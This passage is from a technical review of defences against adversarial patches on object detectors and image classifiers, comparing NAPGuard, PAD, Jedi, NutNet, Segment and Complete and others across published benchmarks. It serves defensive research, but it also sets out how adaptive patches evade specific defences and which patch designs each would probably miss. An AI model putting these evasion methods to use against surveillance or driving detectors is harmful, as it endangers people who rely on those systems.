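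NAPGuard is an ordinary object detector, YOLOv5, trained to report only one kind of object, a patch. It puts a box around the patch and leaves the removal to another component. Wu and colleagues start from the idea that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its fine detail. In a naturalistic patch this detail resembles that of the surroundings, which makes it difficult to learn. During training they therefore also show the detector a sharpened copy of each image,

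G(x) = x − ∇²x

where ∇² is the Laplacian, a filter that responds to abrupt local changes. Sharpening strengthens fine detail everywhere, so the patch stands out less. The training loss is

(1 − α) L_d + α L_a + β L_p

with α = 0.4 and β = 10. L_d is the detection loss on the original image and L_a the same loss on the sharpened copy. L_p is the mean squared difference between the detector's internal features for the two versions, which pushes it towards features that sharpening does not change. When NAPGuard runs, it first applies a filter that keeps only the broad light and dark areas of the image. It then blurs the original wherever the filtered image is more than two standard deviations above its mean, so as to weaken the natural content.

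NAPGuard's AP for finding patches averaged 91.0 on the three kinds of naturalistic patch, compared with 52.9 for the same detector trained on GAP without the new training or the blurring step. Nearly all of the gain came from the new training. The blurring step raised the average by 1.1 points when used alone and by less than 0.1 when added to the new training.

In the same experiments, Segment and Complete and PatchZero have an AP of 0 on all three kinds. These zeros make the failure look somewhat worse than it is. GAP has boxes but no pixel masks, so Wu and colleagues could not retrain the two segmenters on it and tested them as originally trained. They then drew a box around each mask the segmenters produced and required an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. A mask can fail this test and still remove enough of a patch to protect the detector. Segment and Complete also scored 0 on two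 kinds of patch that are not naturalistic, so a natural look can't be the only reason it failed.

Wu and colleagues also divided the test images into three levels of difficulty, based on how well the plain detector did on each patch. NAPGuard beat the plain detector by 61 points on the hardest level, but that level consists of the plain detector's worst cases, which favours any alternative with different weaknesses. The gain over all test images, from 76.8 to 92.2, is a fairer measure. The main experiments measure how well NAPGuard finds patches. They do not test whether a protected model then works, and they include no attack on NAPGuard itself. Since NAPGuard is a standard detector, an attacker who has its weights could presumably hide the patch from it with the methods that hide pedestrians from YOLO.

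Making varied patches takes a lot of computation. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, reduced the computation needed with a method called Incremental Patch Generation. The usual method optimizes one universal patch on all available images. Incremental Patch Generation optimizes a patch on a random subset of about 550 images for 200 rounds, saves the result, then draws a new subset and continues from the saved patch with the step size reset. It produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, whereas the usual method took 49.40 hours to produce one. The patches were slightly weaker, with an attack success rate of 60.0% compared with 66.9% for the usual method.

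Lee and colleagues used 50 such patches to retrain the object detector itself, without a finder. On those patches, the share of objects the detector missed fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. When they made new patches to attack the retrained detector, it missed 58.8%. Training on varied patches had therefore given the detector almost no protection against new ones made for it. Segment and Complete found a similar result for its segmenter after training on 50,000 fixed patches.

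Even the result on familiar patches is doubtful. The retrained detector's mAP, here averaged over a range of IoU thresholds, was 75.5 on images with those patches but 46.8 on clean images, and covering part of an image should not make its objects easier to find. The detector may have learned that a patch marks an object, as Chiang, Chan and Wu suspected of the adjusted detector in their MaskNet experiments. Alternatively, the test images may have overlapped with the training images. Lee and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

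### Finding patches without training on them

*We Can Always Catch You* (2021) distinguishes detectors that look for the signature of known patches from slower ones that need no signature and can therefore catch unknown attacks. Several later defences avoid training on patches so that they too can catch unknown attacks. They still have to assume something about how a patch differs from ordinary content, but their designers choose that assumption rather than deriving it from a training set.

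PAD assumes that a patch has little to do with its surroundings and differs from them in image quality. It works in four steps.

1. A window slides over the image. For each position, PAD computes the mutual information between the window and its four neighbours, I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], and takes the average. The sum is zero when the pixel values in one window reveal nothing about those in the other.
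2. PAD compresses the image again as a JPEG at several quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. An area with a different compression history should change by a different amount.
3. It scales both maps to the range from 0 to 255, averages them, keeps the highest 20% of values and removes scattered specks.
4. The Segment Anything Model, a public network that outlines every region in a picture, supplies candidate shapes. PAD blacks out each region that is more than half covered by the remaining values.

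The first step is puzzling because an intruding patch should have low mutual information with its neighbours, but the published formulas keep the highest values and no step inverts the map. Either the paper omits an inversion step, or the measure works for another reason. Suppose PAD estimates the probabilities by pairing pixels at the same position in two small windows. If every pixel in window A has a different value, then each value in A identifies a position and therefore the matching pixel in B. The estimated mutual information then equals the entropy of B, even if both windows contain pure noise. The first map would then mostly measure how busy the texture is.

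The second map, the compression map, also deserves caution because the results in these experiments depend mostly on it. In a test with YOLOv8 on five patches, the mAP averaged 84.0 with the compression map alone, 78.6 with the mutual-information map alone and 84.4 with both. The experimenters had pasted the patches into finished photographs, which creates the difference in quality that the compression map detects. *PAD* acknowledges that this difference may be weaker when somebody prints a patch and photographs it with the rest of the scene.

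PAD still has a large lead on natural-looking patches, and it found 66% of them. It hardly changed the scores on clean images. With YOLOv5, it raised the average mAP on natural-looking patches from 34.8 to 62.9, but the mAP on clean images was 95.7, so many of these patches still did harm. Step 3 limits how much of the picture the patches can cover, although the paper says that PAD sets no such limit. If only 20% of the pixels remain, they cannot cover more than half of a single region much larger than 40% of the picture. None of the attacks in the paper's main experiments takes PAD into account.

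Jedi, a 2023 defence by Tarchoun and colleagues, looks for high entropy. The entropy of a window is

H = − Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of pixels with each value. A window of one uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and one in which all 256 grey levels are equally common has 8. Jedi marks windows above a threshold and uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, to complete the patch's shape. It then repaints the area from its surroundings. The threshold depends on the typical entropy of clean images and of patches, and the shape-completing network needs training data, so Jedi is not entirely free of assumptions from examples.

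Jedi's scores in the table are uneven, even though the *PAD* team tuned Jedi's settings for some patches. *PAD* attributes the unstable results to other high-entropy areas, such as leaves, crowds and printed text. On the 75-pixel noise patches, Jedi covered at least half of the patch in only 9% of cases, yet the mAP rose from 52.5 to 94.2. Jedi may have removed just enough of each patch to disable it. Alternatively, its processing may have disrupted the patches without finding them, as *PAD* gives the resizing in Jedi's autoencoder as the reason for a similar effect in another test.

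Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, built NutNet to stop both patches that hide objects and patches that make a detector report false ones. NutNet learns to reconstruct clean images only, so an area it reconstructs badly is unlike anything in its training data and is therefore suspect. DiffPAD and DisPatch use the same principle with large diffusion models, whereas NutNet is designed to run in real time. Like them, it should be vulnerable to harmful patches that the network can reconstruct well.

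Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Masking*, locate a patch by its influence on the classifier rather than its appearance. They first collect images that the classifier assigns to a given class and factorize its internal activations into a few recurring patterns, called concepts. For a class of dogs, one concept might correspond to ears and another to fur. They rank the concepts by how much of the variation in the classifier's output each one explains. For a new image, the defence takes the two top concepts for the predicted class, finds the 5% of pixels that activate each most strongly, and blurs them. After a successful attack the predicted class is wrong, so the defence blurs the pixels that look most like evidence for that wrong class.

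The test used ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and included only attacked images that the undefended classifier mislabeled. The figures are percentages of images labeled correctly.

| Defence | Clean images | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 96.9 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
| Concept-Based Masking, 5% of pixels | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
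| Concept-Based Masking, 1% of pixels | 99.6 | 61.8 | 57.2 | 52.1 |

The comparison probably favours the new method, because Mehrotra and colleagues reduced PatchCleanser's masks from six to three. With fewer masks, each must be larger to cover every possible patch position, and larger masks hide more of the object. PatchCleanser can also certify some of its answers, which the concept method cannot.

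The number of pixels blurred limits the patch size that Mehrotra and colleagues' defence can handle, although they call it independent of patch size. Two concepts at 5% each cover at most 10% of the image, so a larger patch would stay partly visible. The last row of the table shows how quickly protection falls when the defence blurs too little. Mehrotra and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, but note that an attacker might manipulate the concept activations. Dutta and Zhang's nearly invisible patches, which often drew the classifier's attention elsewhere, give some reason to expect such an attack to work.

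### The patch each approach would miss

The entries in the last column are predictions from how each defence works.

| Approach | Assumption about a patch | Patch that should escape |
|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete, PatchZero | It looks like the training patches | A picture of something ordinary that still misleads the model |
| NAPGuard | The harm lies in fine detail of a kind found in GAP | A smooth pattern of broad colour areas |
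| PAD | It has a clear outline, a busy texture and a different compression history | A printed pattern that continues the cloth around it |
| Jedi | Its entropy is higher than that of ordinary content | A design in two or three flat colours |
| NutNet | A network trained on clean images reconstructs it badly | A patch made of content the network reconstructs well |
| Concept-Based Masking | It is small and dominates the top two concepts | A patch that spreads its effect over many concepts |

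Newer defences still make assumptions of this kind. *AntiStyler*, from 2026, masks pixels whose style is "random", so it might miss a patch with a regular pattern.

For most of the patches in the last column, nobody has published an experiment testing whether they can do enough harm. A flat two-colour design has at most 1 bit of entropy per window, far below the 8-bit maximum, but using only two colours also gives the attacker much less freedom. Dutta and Zhang's patches are a better candidate against PAD because they need not create a new outline for the Segment Anything Model to find. They fooled image classifiers, but it is not known whether such patches can also mislead object detectors.

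A defender could also run several of these finders together, so that a patch has to satisfy several conditions at once to escape detection. The protection would depend on how the defence combines the finders' maps. PAD averages its two maps, so an area with the highest possible score on one and the lowest on the other gets 127.5 out of 255 and may fall below the cut-off. An attacker might therefore need to defeat only one of the two. Masking everything that either finder marks would close this gap, but would also remove any ordinary content that either finder mistakes for a patch.

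## An independent benchmark of eleven defences

Researchers who introduce a patch finder choose their own patches, photographs and detectors, so similar scores for two defences may come from very different tests. Zheng and colleagues ran the same tests on eleven published defences, none of them their own. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard gave the best protection against attackers who ignored the defence. Segment and Complete did far worse than these three, and much worse than in its own paper. The results for attackers who knew the defence are harder to interpret, because some defences faced much better attacks than others.

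### How the benchmark works

The task is to detect people. Zheng and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of people from the test sets of INRIA and COCO, padded or resized them to 416 by 416 pixels, and put a patch on every person. All the patches are universal. Each one minimizes

E[ L(f(A(x, δ, t))) ] + λ L_tv(δ)

where δ is the patch, f the detector and t a random change such as rotation or scaling. L is typically the detector's confidence that it has found a person, so here the attacker wants a low value. The second term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalizing it makes the patch smoother.

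The dataset has 94 patches with 1,000 images for each, or 94,000 images in total. Eight attack methods, each used against eleven detectors, produced 88 of the patches, and five more methods, each used against one or two detectors, produced the other six. The dataset is less varied than it looks, because three of the eight methods are the same attack, T-SEA, with different update rules, and two others are versions of one method for making clothing textures. The remaining three are AdvPatch, an early printable patch against person detectors, and GNAP and DM-NAP, which produce natural-looking dogs using a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model, respectively.

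Zheng and colleagues tested each patch on the detector whose weights they had used to make it, and they call this a worst-case threat. That is true for an undefended detector, but the worst case for a defence would be a patch optimized against both the detector and the defence, which they tried separately.

Several defences also differ from their published forms. Zheng and colleagues ran Segment and Complete with its published weights, but DIFFender's code was incomplete, so they rebuilt parts of it from the paper. They turned Ad-YOLO's patch boxes into masks and removed the masked areas. The good score for Local Gradients Smoothing comes from an improved version, in which they replaced the original darkening step with the fill used for the other defences, because darkening does little against smooth patches.

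### Average and lowest scores

The table gives AP for people at an IoU of 0.5. The lowest score is for the worst combination of attack and detector. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network.

| Defence | Mean under attack | Lowest under attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | 92.7 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 |
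| Segment and Complete | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 |

The top three defences perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case result. It is also fast, at 71 milliseconds per image, while PAD takes about 30 seconds. Segment and Complete is the fastest, at 44 milliseconds, and does not reduce performance on clean images.

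NutNet did well on average but failed on YOLOv7. Without a defence, YOLOv7 resisted the patches fairly well, with an AP of 65.1, and NutNet lowered this to 63.7. On clean images, NutNet lowered YOLOv7's AP from 95.6 to 87.2. DIFFender lowered the AP under attack even more, from 65.1 to 56.5. If a detector is already fairly robust, a defence that removes too much ordinary content can be worse than none.

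The 30.7 for no defence is doubtful as a baseline. For five of the eight attacks, Zheng and colleagues also report separate scores:

| Attack | No defence | Segment and Complete | DIFFender | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 47.6 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| TC-EGA (clothing texture) | 44.4 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
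| GNAP (dog) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP (dog) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 81.3 |

The undefended scores in this table would average 32.4 over all eight attacks, still above 30.7, even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero. The two tables therefore cannot both be averages over the same patches and detectors. Perhaps the 30.7 is an average of each detector's worst result, or the second table covers fewer detectors. The first explanation seems more likely because the defended scores average 61.0 for Segment and Complete and 76.5 for NutNet, almost the same as in the main table.

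If so, subtracting 30.7 from the other averages greatly exaggerates the defences' benefit. Over these five attacks, the average gain is 9.0 points for Segment and Complete, 7.8 for DIFFender, 23.5 for NAPGuard, and 24.6 each for PAD and NutNet.

### Accurate masks and effective defences

NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches far better than any other defence's, but attacks had the lowest success rate against NutNet. Zheng and colleagues measured the match by the intersection over union (IoU) of mask and patch, which they calculated in two ways. One pools the pixels of all images before dividing, which gives large patches more weight, and the other averages the IoUs of the individual images.

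Against T-SEA, Segment and Complete had a higher pooled IoU than NutNet (21.2% versus 18.1%), but it raised AP by only 12.2 points, compared with 31.5 for NutNet. This is because IoU penalizes missed patch pixels and wrongly marked background pixels equally, while they affect the detector very differently. Suppose a patch has 10,000 pixels. A mask that covers 2,100 of them and nothing else has an IoU of 21%, and so does a mask that covers the whole patch plus 37,600 pixels of background. The first mask leaves most of the patch in the image, while the second removes all of it and does little harm if the extra pixels are sky or pavement.

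The example pictures show this difference. Segment and Complete tends to produce small masks that lie mostly inside the patch, while PAD often marks background as well. The finders located large patches more accurately than small ones, but the detectors still did worse on images with large patches.

Zheng and colleagues recommend judging a defence by the AP of the attacked objects, which agreed well with attack success rates in their tests. This is expected, since both measures are calculated from the detector's output after the defence has run. Still, the recommendation matters for defences like NAPGuard, whose paper mainly reported how well it finds patches.

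### Why natural-looking patches escape

Segment and Complete appears to have missed the dog patches entirely, with a pooled IoU of 0.07% for GNAP and 1.3% for DM-NAP. The other finders also improved detection less on these patches, but there was less room for improvement because the dog patches harmed the undefended detectors much less than the other patches did.

Zheng and colleagues dispute the *NAPGuard* paper's explanation that the fine detail in a natural-looking patch resembles its surroundings. They found that natural-looking patches and the others contain similar amounts of fine and coarse detail. But this comparison cannot settle the question, since two textures can contain equal amounts of fine detail and still look different to a network.

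Their own explanation is that natural-looking patches lie outside the distribution the finders have learned. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images through the features that the Inception network computes for them. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The distance between two sets of patches is zero when their means and covariances are the same. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, Zheng and colleagues found distances of 57 to 75 among T-SEA, AdvPatch and TC-EGA. The two dog patches were 149 to 173 away from these and 138 away from each other. A finder trained on patches like the first three would be unlikely to recognize either dog patch.

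The TC-EGA patch, an exception among those made against YOLOv2, gives their explanation some support. It does not look natural, and it was 163 away from T-SEA and 142 from AdvPatch. NAPGuard protected YOLOv2 poorly against it, with an AP of 47.5, compared with 72.9 for T-SEA and 68.4 for AdvPatch.

The explanation fits NutNet less well. NutNet has learned only what clean images look like, so the relevant distance is from clean samples. For the Faster R-CNN patches, this distance was larger for the dogs (156 and 159) than for the others (91 to 127), which should make the dogs easier for NutNet to find. Its masks were indeed more accurate on GNAP (38.9% IoU) than on T-SEA, but less accurate on DM-NAP (13.0%).

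### Retraining on the new dataset

If the finders fail because their training data are too narrow, broader data should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three finders on 60% of their dataset, entirely leaving out two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, which make patches for clothing and account for how cloth bends. The table gives AP before and after retraining.

| Patch | In the training data? | Segment and Complete | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
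|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | yes | 51.8 → 71.6 | 66.6 → 72.5 | 83.6 → 86.3 |
| AdvPatch | yes | 56.5 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 72.1 | 78.5 → 85.1 |
| GNAP | yes | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
| DM-NAP | yes | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
| AdvCloak | no | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt | no | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

The published version of Segment and Complete gave no useful protection against AdvCloak, but retraining brought it almost level with NAPGuard. Only the last two rows test the finders on new patches, because in the other rows the retrained finder was trained on the same patches in different photographs. Ad-YOLO's small gain on AdvCloak shows that some designs benefit little from broader data.

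The paper's headline average improvement of 15.09 points comes from 21 comparisons of this kind, including a set for TC-EGA. Segment and Complete's gain on AdvCloak contributes 3.2 of those points.

Much of that gain is possible with a far smaller dataset. When Zheng and colleagues retrained Segment and Complete on one such dataset, GAP, it scored 63.2 on AdvCloak and 45.1 on AdvTshirt. But retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT, a collection of about a thousand photographs of printed patches, lowered its AdvCloak score from 52.2 to 43.9.

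Zheng and colleagues report no attack aimed at the retrained finders. In earlier work, training on many fixed patches did little against such attacks.

### Other shapes, false people and photographs

The supplement tests different patch shapes, giving AP after each defence for a square (T-SEA), a rectangle (AdvCloak), a circle, a dog-shaped patch and one with a cartoon pattern. The caption states that lower AP is better, but the surrounding discussion makes clear that this is a mistake.

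Segment and Complete scored 48.9 on the square, 4.2 on the rectangle and between 40.4 and 54.2 on the other three shapes. PAD and NutNet scored at least 78.6 on every shape except the rectangle, where they scored 59.0 and 64.1. But each shape comes from a different attack method, and the supplement gives no undefended scores, so the effect of a patch's shape can't be separated from that of its pattern.

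NAPGuard scored lowest on the rectangle, at 52.2. It scored 78.5 on the square and almost as high, 74.1 to 77.4, on the three other shapes. These results do not support Zheng and colleagues' claim that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes than on squares and rectangles because it draws rectangular boxes.

The benchmark also included an appearing attack, a patch that makes YOLOv2 detect people in photographs that contain none. A lower AP for people therefore indicates a better defence. Without a defence, the AP was 35.4. PAD and NutNet reduced it to 0, NAPGuard to 1.0, and Segment and Complete to 18.2. With Ad-YOLO it was 35.1, because that detector classified the patches as people rather than as patches.

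The choice of fill made little difference. Black did somewhat better than grey, and inpainting helped some finders and hurt others.

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues chose 30 types of patch, printed them, and took 540 pictures with a phone at three distances, under five levels of light and from many angles. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from 60 to 85. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, probably because patches work best at those angles.

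Defences that had done well on pasted patches generally did well on photographed ones too, except PAD. It removed the patches but also masked people, and many other defences overtook it. One reason may be that a photographed patch has the same compression history as its surroundings.

### The adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack has to be tailored to the defence, so the attacks differed between defences. Zheng and colleagues present the scores in a chart and describe them in words.

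| Defence | What the attacker did | Result, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | Repeated the attack from the defence's own paper | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | Repeated the attack from the defence's own paper | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | Repeated the attack from the defence's own paper | Less affected than NutNet |
| Jedi, Zmask | Repeated the attacks from the defences' own papers | Relatively robust |
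| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | Added the patch detector's output to the loss | Vulnerable |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Added smoothness to the loss | Easily bypassed |
| PAD | Forced the patch to match its surroundings | Largely unaffected |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that complex or random models, and models that rely on universal properties of patches, resist adaptive attacks relatively well. They attribute PAD's resistance to the Segment Anything Model, saying that an attacker cannot trace gradients through it. But an attacker can compute that model's gradients, because it is a neural network. The yes-or-no choices around it obstruct the attacker, in the same way as the thresholds in Segment and Complete.

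An attacker may not need those gradients, because PAD's texture and compression maps determine which of the model's regions to remove. The attacker could replace the calculations behind the maps with smooth approximations and directly lower the patch's values in the maps. Zheng and colleagues do not describe such an attack.

Matching the surroundings is an especially poor strategy for a universal patch, since one patch cannot match a red coat, a striped shirt and a brick wall at once. If the adaptive patches were universal like the others in the benchmark, trying to match the surroundings weakened them without camouflaging them much. PAD may be robust, but this attack is weak evidence for it, and an image-specific patch would be a fairer test.

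Constraints on appearance can work when the attacker derives them from the defence's threshold. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Their defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense, uses a wavelet transform to measure the strength of detail at several scales, and blurs any area where the strength at scale i exceeds 2^(i−1)θ, with θ = 0.17. They prove that changing every pixel by at most ε changes the strength at scale i by at most 2^i·ε.

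An attacker can therefore keep all pixel values between 0.5 − θ/2 and 0.5 + θ/2. Such a patch differs from plain grey by at most θ/2, so the strength inside it never exceeds the threshold of 2^i·θ/2. When an ordinary Faster R-CNN followed the defence, these low-contrast patches lowered AP to 58.8, while an attack using the gradient through the whole pipeline only lowered it to 71.7.

DIFFender's result is also hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack from the DIFFender paper, but that attack had shown signs of weakness in the original experiments. Their reconstruction of DIFFender also gave so little protection in the ordinary tests that a stronger attack could reduce it only slightly further. They explain the result by saying that the diffusion model's randomness makes the attack harder to optimize, but this explanation remains untested.

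### Retests by other groups

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared their defence with many others under adaptive attack. They optimized universal AdvPatch patches against Faster R-CNN with each defence in place and tested them on people in INRIA photographs. They used the official weights for both NAPGuard and Segment and Complete, but rebuilt PatchZero and Ad-YOLO from the papers, so flaws in the rebuilt versions could have lowered their scores.

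Faster R-CNN had an AP of 96.2 on clean images and 37.3 under attack. PatchZero raised the AP under attack to only 38.5 and Ad-YOLO to only 39.0, while NAPGuard raised it to 47.0, Segment and Complete to 57.1 and Jedi to 64.4. Segment and Complete is described in the text as the best defence without adversarial training, but Jedi has a higher AP in the table. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, where the attacker ignored the defence, Faster R-CNN had a mean AP of 85.8 with NAPGuard. The two benchmarks used different patches, but most of the difference in AP probably comes from the attacker's knowledge of NAPGuard.

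Li and colleagues also optimized patterns to cover all of a computer-generated person's clothing. Against these patterns, Faster R-CNN's AP was at most 4.3 with any of these finders in place.

Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same figures for the older defences. The two papers share authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The second paper does add a larger patch, AdvTshirt, and a detector adversarially trained against faint noise over the whole image. The table gives AP for people under adaptive attack.

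| Defence | Ordinary detector, AdvPatch | Ordinary detector, AdvTshirt | Adversarially trained detector, AdvPatch | Adversarially trained detector, AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 8.9 | 55.5 | 9.6 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 24.8 | 3.5 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 10.9 | 82.1 | 36.8 |
| Segment and Complete | 57.7 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 9.0 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 27.4 | 72.0 | 30.2 |
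| Adversarial Spectrum Defense | 58.8 | 60.2 | 88.0 | 62.0 |

Segment and Complete left the adversarially trained detector's AdvPatch score unchanged at 55.46. The segmenter most likely marked nothing that affected the score. Patches that fool this detector have unusually strong contrast at every scale, according to the wavelet measurements, so they may look unlike anything in the segmenter's training data.

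The 57.7 for the ordinary detector may still overstate the robustness of Segment and Complete, because Zhang and colleagues treated its whole cleaning step as the identity when computing gradients. This is a poor approximation of a step that blacks out the patch.

Under attack, the ordinary detector scored 24.8 with Local Gradients Smoothing and 37.0 without it, although the defence hardly affected clean images. The attack on the undefended detector may therefore have missed more harmful patches, and differences of ten points between other rows could also be partly due to luck in optimizing the patches.

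*PBCAT* also weakens one of the original reasons for building a separate finder, which was that Liu and colleagues had found adversarial training of the detector slow and largely ineffective against patches. Using adversarial training, Li and colleagues got an AP of 77.6 against AdvPatch, 20 points more than Segment and Complete. According to the paper's appendix, training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, about as many card-hours as Liu and colleagues had used for a single epoch.

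The method saves time by using one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the attack. It places a patch at random within a person's or object's box, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds faint noise, of at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, to the entire image. Training on plain square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8, and choosing squares by their gradients raised it to 77.6. Li and colleagues measured these scores with their own attack, but the defence has no mask or threshold to obscure the gradient, so the attacker can compute it exactly.

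The benchmark's leading defences also perform poorly on driving scenes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard against patches optimized on YOLOv2. NAPGuard's AP for finding the patches was 99.5 on INRIA but between 42.9 and 58.2 on four sets of high-resolution driving images, where people and patches are small. On two of those sets, the attack succeeded more often after PAD processed the images. On KITTI, for example, its success rate rose from 38.4% to 50.7%. PAD often missed the patches and sometimes masked buildings behind pedestrians.

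### The disagreement over Segment and Complete

On COCO, Segment and Complete recovered 86% of the mAP that Faster R-CNN lost to Liu and colleagues' adaptive patches. With the same weights, it recovered 34% of the lost AP in Li and colleagues' adaptive tests. Zheng and colleagues separately list five attacks that were not adapted to the defence, yet it recovered only about 22% of the loss from those attacks, if the scores cover all eleven detectors.

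The kind of patch explains much of this. Liu and colleagues optimized a new patch for each image and put no penalty on abrupt changes between pixels, which produces noisy squares like those in the segmenter's training data. The later tests used universal patches, mostly with a smoothness penalty. The best evidence for this explanation is the comparison in *PAD*, which used the same photographs and detector throughout and found that Segment and Complete did far better against noise patches than against printable or natural-looking ones.

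The retraining results are consistent with this. The segmenter found AdvCloak patches after it was trained on other universal patches, so its architecture can find them. But the new training data also differed in patch size, placement and photographs, so this experiment alone does not show that smoothness was the cause.

The number of patches seems to matter much less. Liu and colleagues used one patch per image, and shape completion can fail when there are several. Zheng and colleagues tested T-SEA with one, two and three patches:

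| Detector and defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, none | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
| YOLOv3, Segment and Complete | 61.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| YOLOv3, NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, none | 43.7 | 41.0 | 36.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Segment and Complete | 67.4 | 65.6 | 61.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, NutNet | 86.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |

Going from one patch to three lowered the detectors' scores about as much with Segment and Complete as without it, and the defence scored far below NutNet even with one patch. Zheng and colleagues ran the certified defence ObjectSeeker in the same test. With YOLOv3, it scored 69.2 for one patch and 68.9 for two, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches.

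The effects of image and patch size are less certain. Liu and colleagues used square patches in the fixed sizes that shape completion expects. The benchmark scales each patch to the person wearing it, so many patches will have other sizes. Nobody has published a test that varies only patch size. Liu and colleagues also averaged their scores over all the classes in COCO, while the later tests counted only people.

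These experiments don't explain why the same adaptive attack barely affected Segment and Complete in its own paper but easily bypassed it in the benchmark. An attacker who optimizes a universal patch averages the gradient over many photographs, which may cancel some of the errors from approximating the gradient through shape completion. Smooth patches may also start so close to the segmenter's blind spots that even a poor gradient is enough.

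## Photographed patches, patterned surfaces and working devices

In most of the experiments so far, researchers pasted patches into existing photographs. When a patch is printed and photographed instead, the printer, lighting, viewing angle and camera usually weaken the attack. But they also change how the patch looks, so a finder trained on pasted patches may miss it.

### Printed patches in APRICOT

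Liu and colleagues tested Segment and Complete on APRICOT, a 2020 collection of 1,011 photographs showing 60 printed patches. APRICOT marks each patch only with a box, so three annotators traced the patches to make pixel-level masks, which Liu and colleagues published as APRICOT-Mask. They trained the segmenter on 873 photographs of 54 patches and tested the defence on the other 138 photographs, of the remaining six.

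APRICOT's creators optimized the patches against three detectors to make them report one of ten kinds of object. Liu and colleagues protected a different model, a Faster R-CNN. The attack succeeded in 11 of 138 test photographs (7.97%) without a defence and in 3 (2.17%) with Segment and Complete. An adversarially trained detector did slightly worse than the undefended one.

The improvement is probably real, since the defence must have stopped at least eight attacks that had worked on the same photographs. But the test used only six patches, so all eight attacks could involve just one or two designs. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the detector still finds the real objects in the scene, so a defence that blacked out every photograph would get the best possible score, 0%.

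This result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it. The undefended detector already resisted the patch in 92% of the photographs, so the defence had few successful attacks to stop. The patches are also older than the segmenter, so nobody could have designed them to evade it. An adaptive attacker would optimize a patch against both the detector and the segmenter, simulating changes in angle, lighting and printed colour, and then print several candidates and keep the best. Printing might spoil the details that hide such a patch from the segmenter, but neither APRICOT nor the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues can show whether it would, because the printed patches in both were made without regard to the finders.

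Wei and colleagues report that DIFFender also worked in real-world scenes and against physical infrared patches. An infrared camera records heat, so an attacker cannot simply print a detailed colour pattern. Earlier infrared attacks used small light bulbs as extra heat sources, or patches that work through their shape and position. Infrared images also contain little texture, so Wei and colleagues added losses for uneven temperature and for edges when tuning DIFFender. Finding an infrared patch is therefore a rather different task from finding a noisy printed square.

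### A patterned car and a Flock camera

If a pattern covers an entire object, blacking out the pattern also blacks out the object. In August 2026, a car covered in such a pattern drove past a surveillance camera in a test of the pattern, not of a patch finder.

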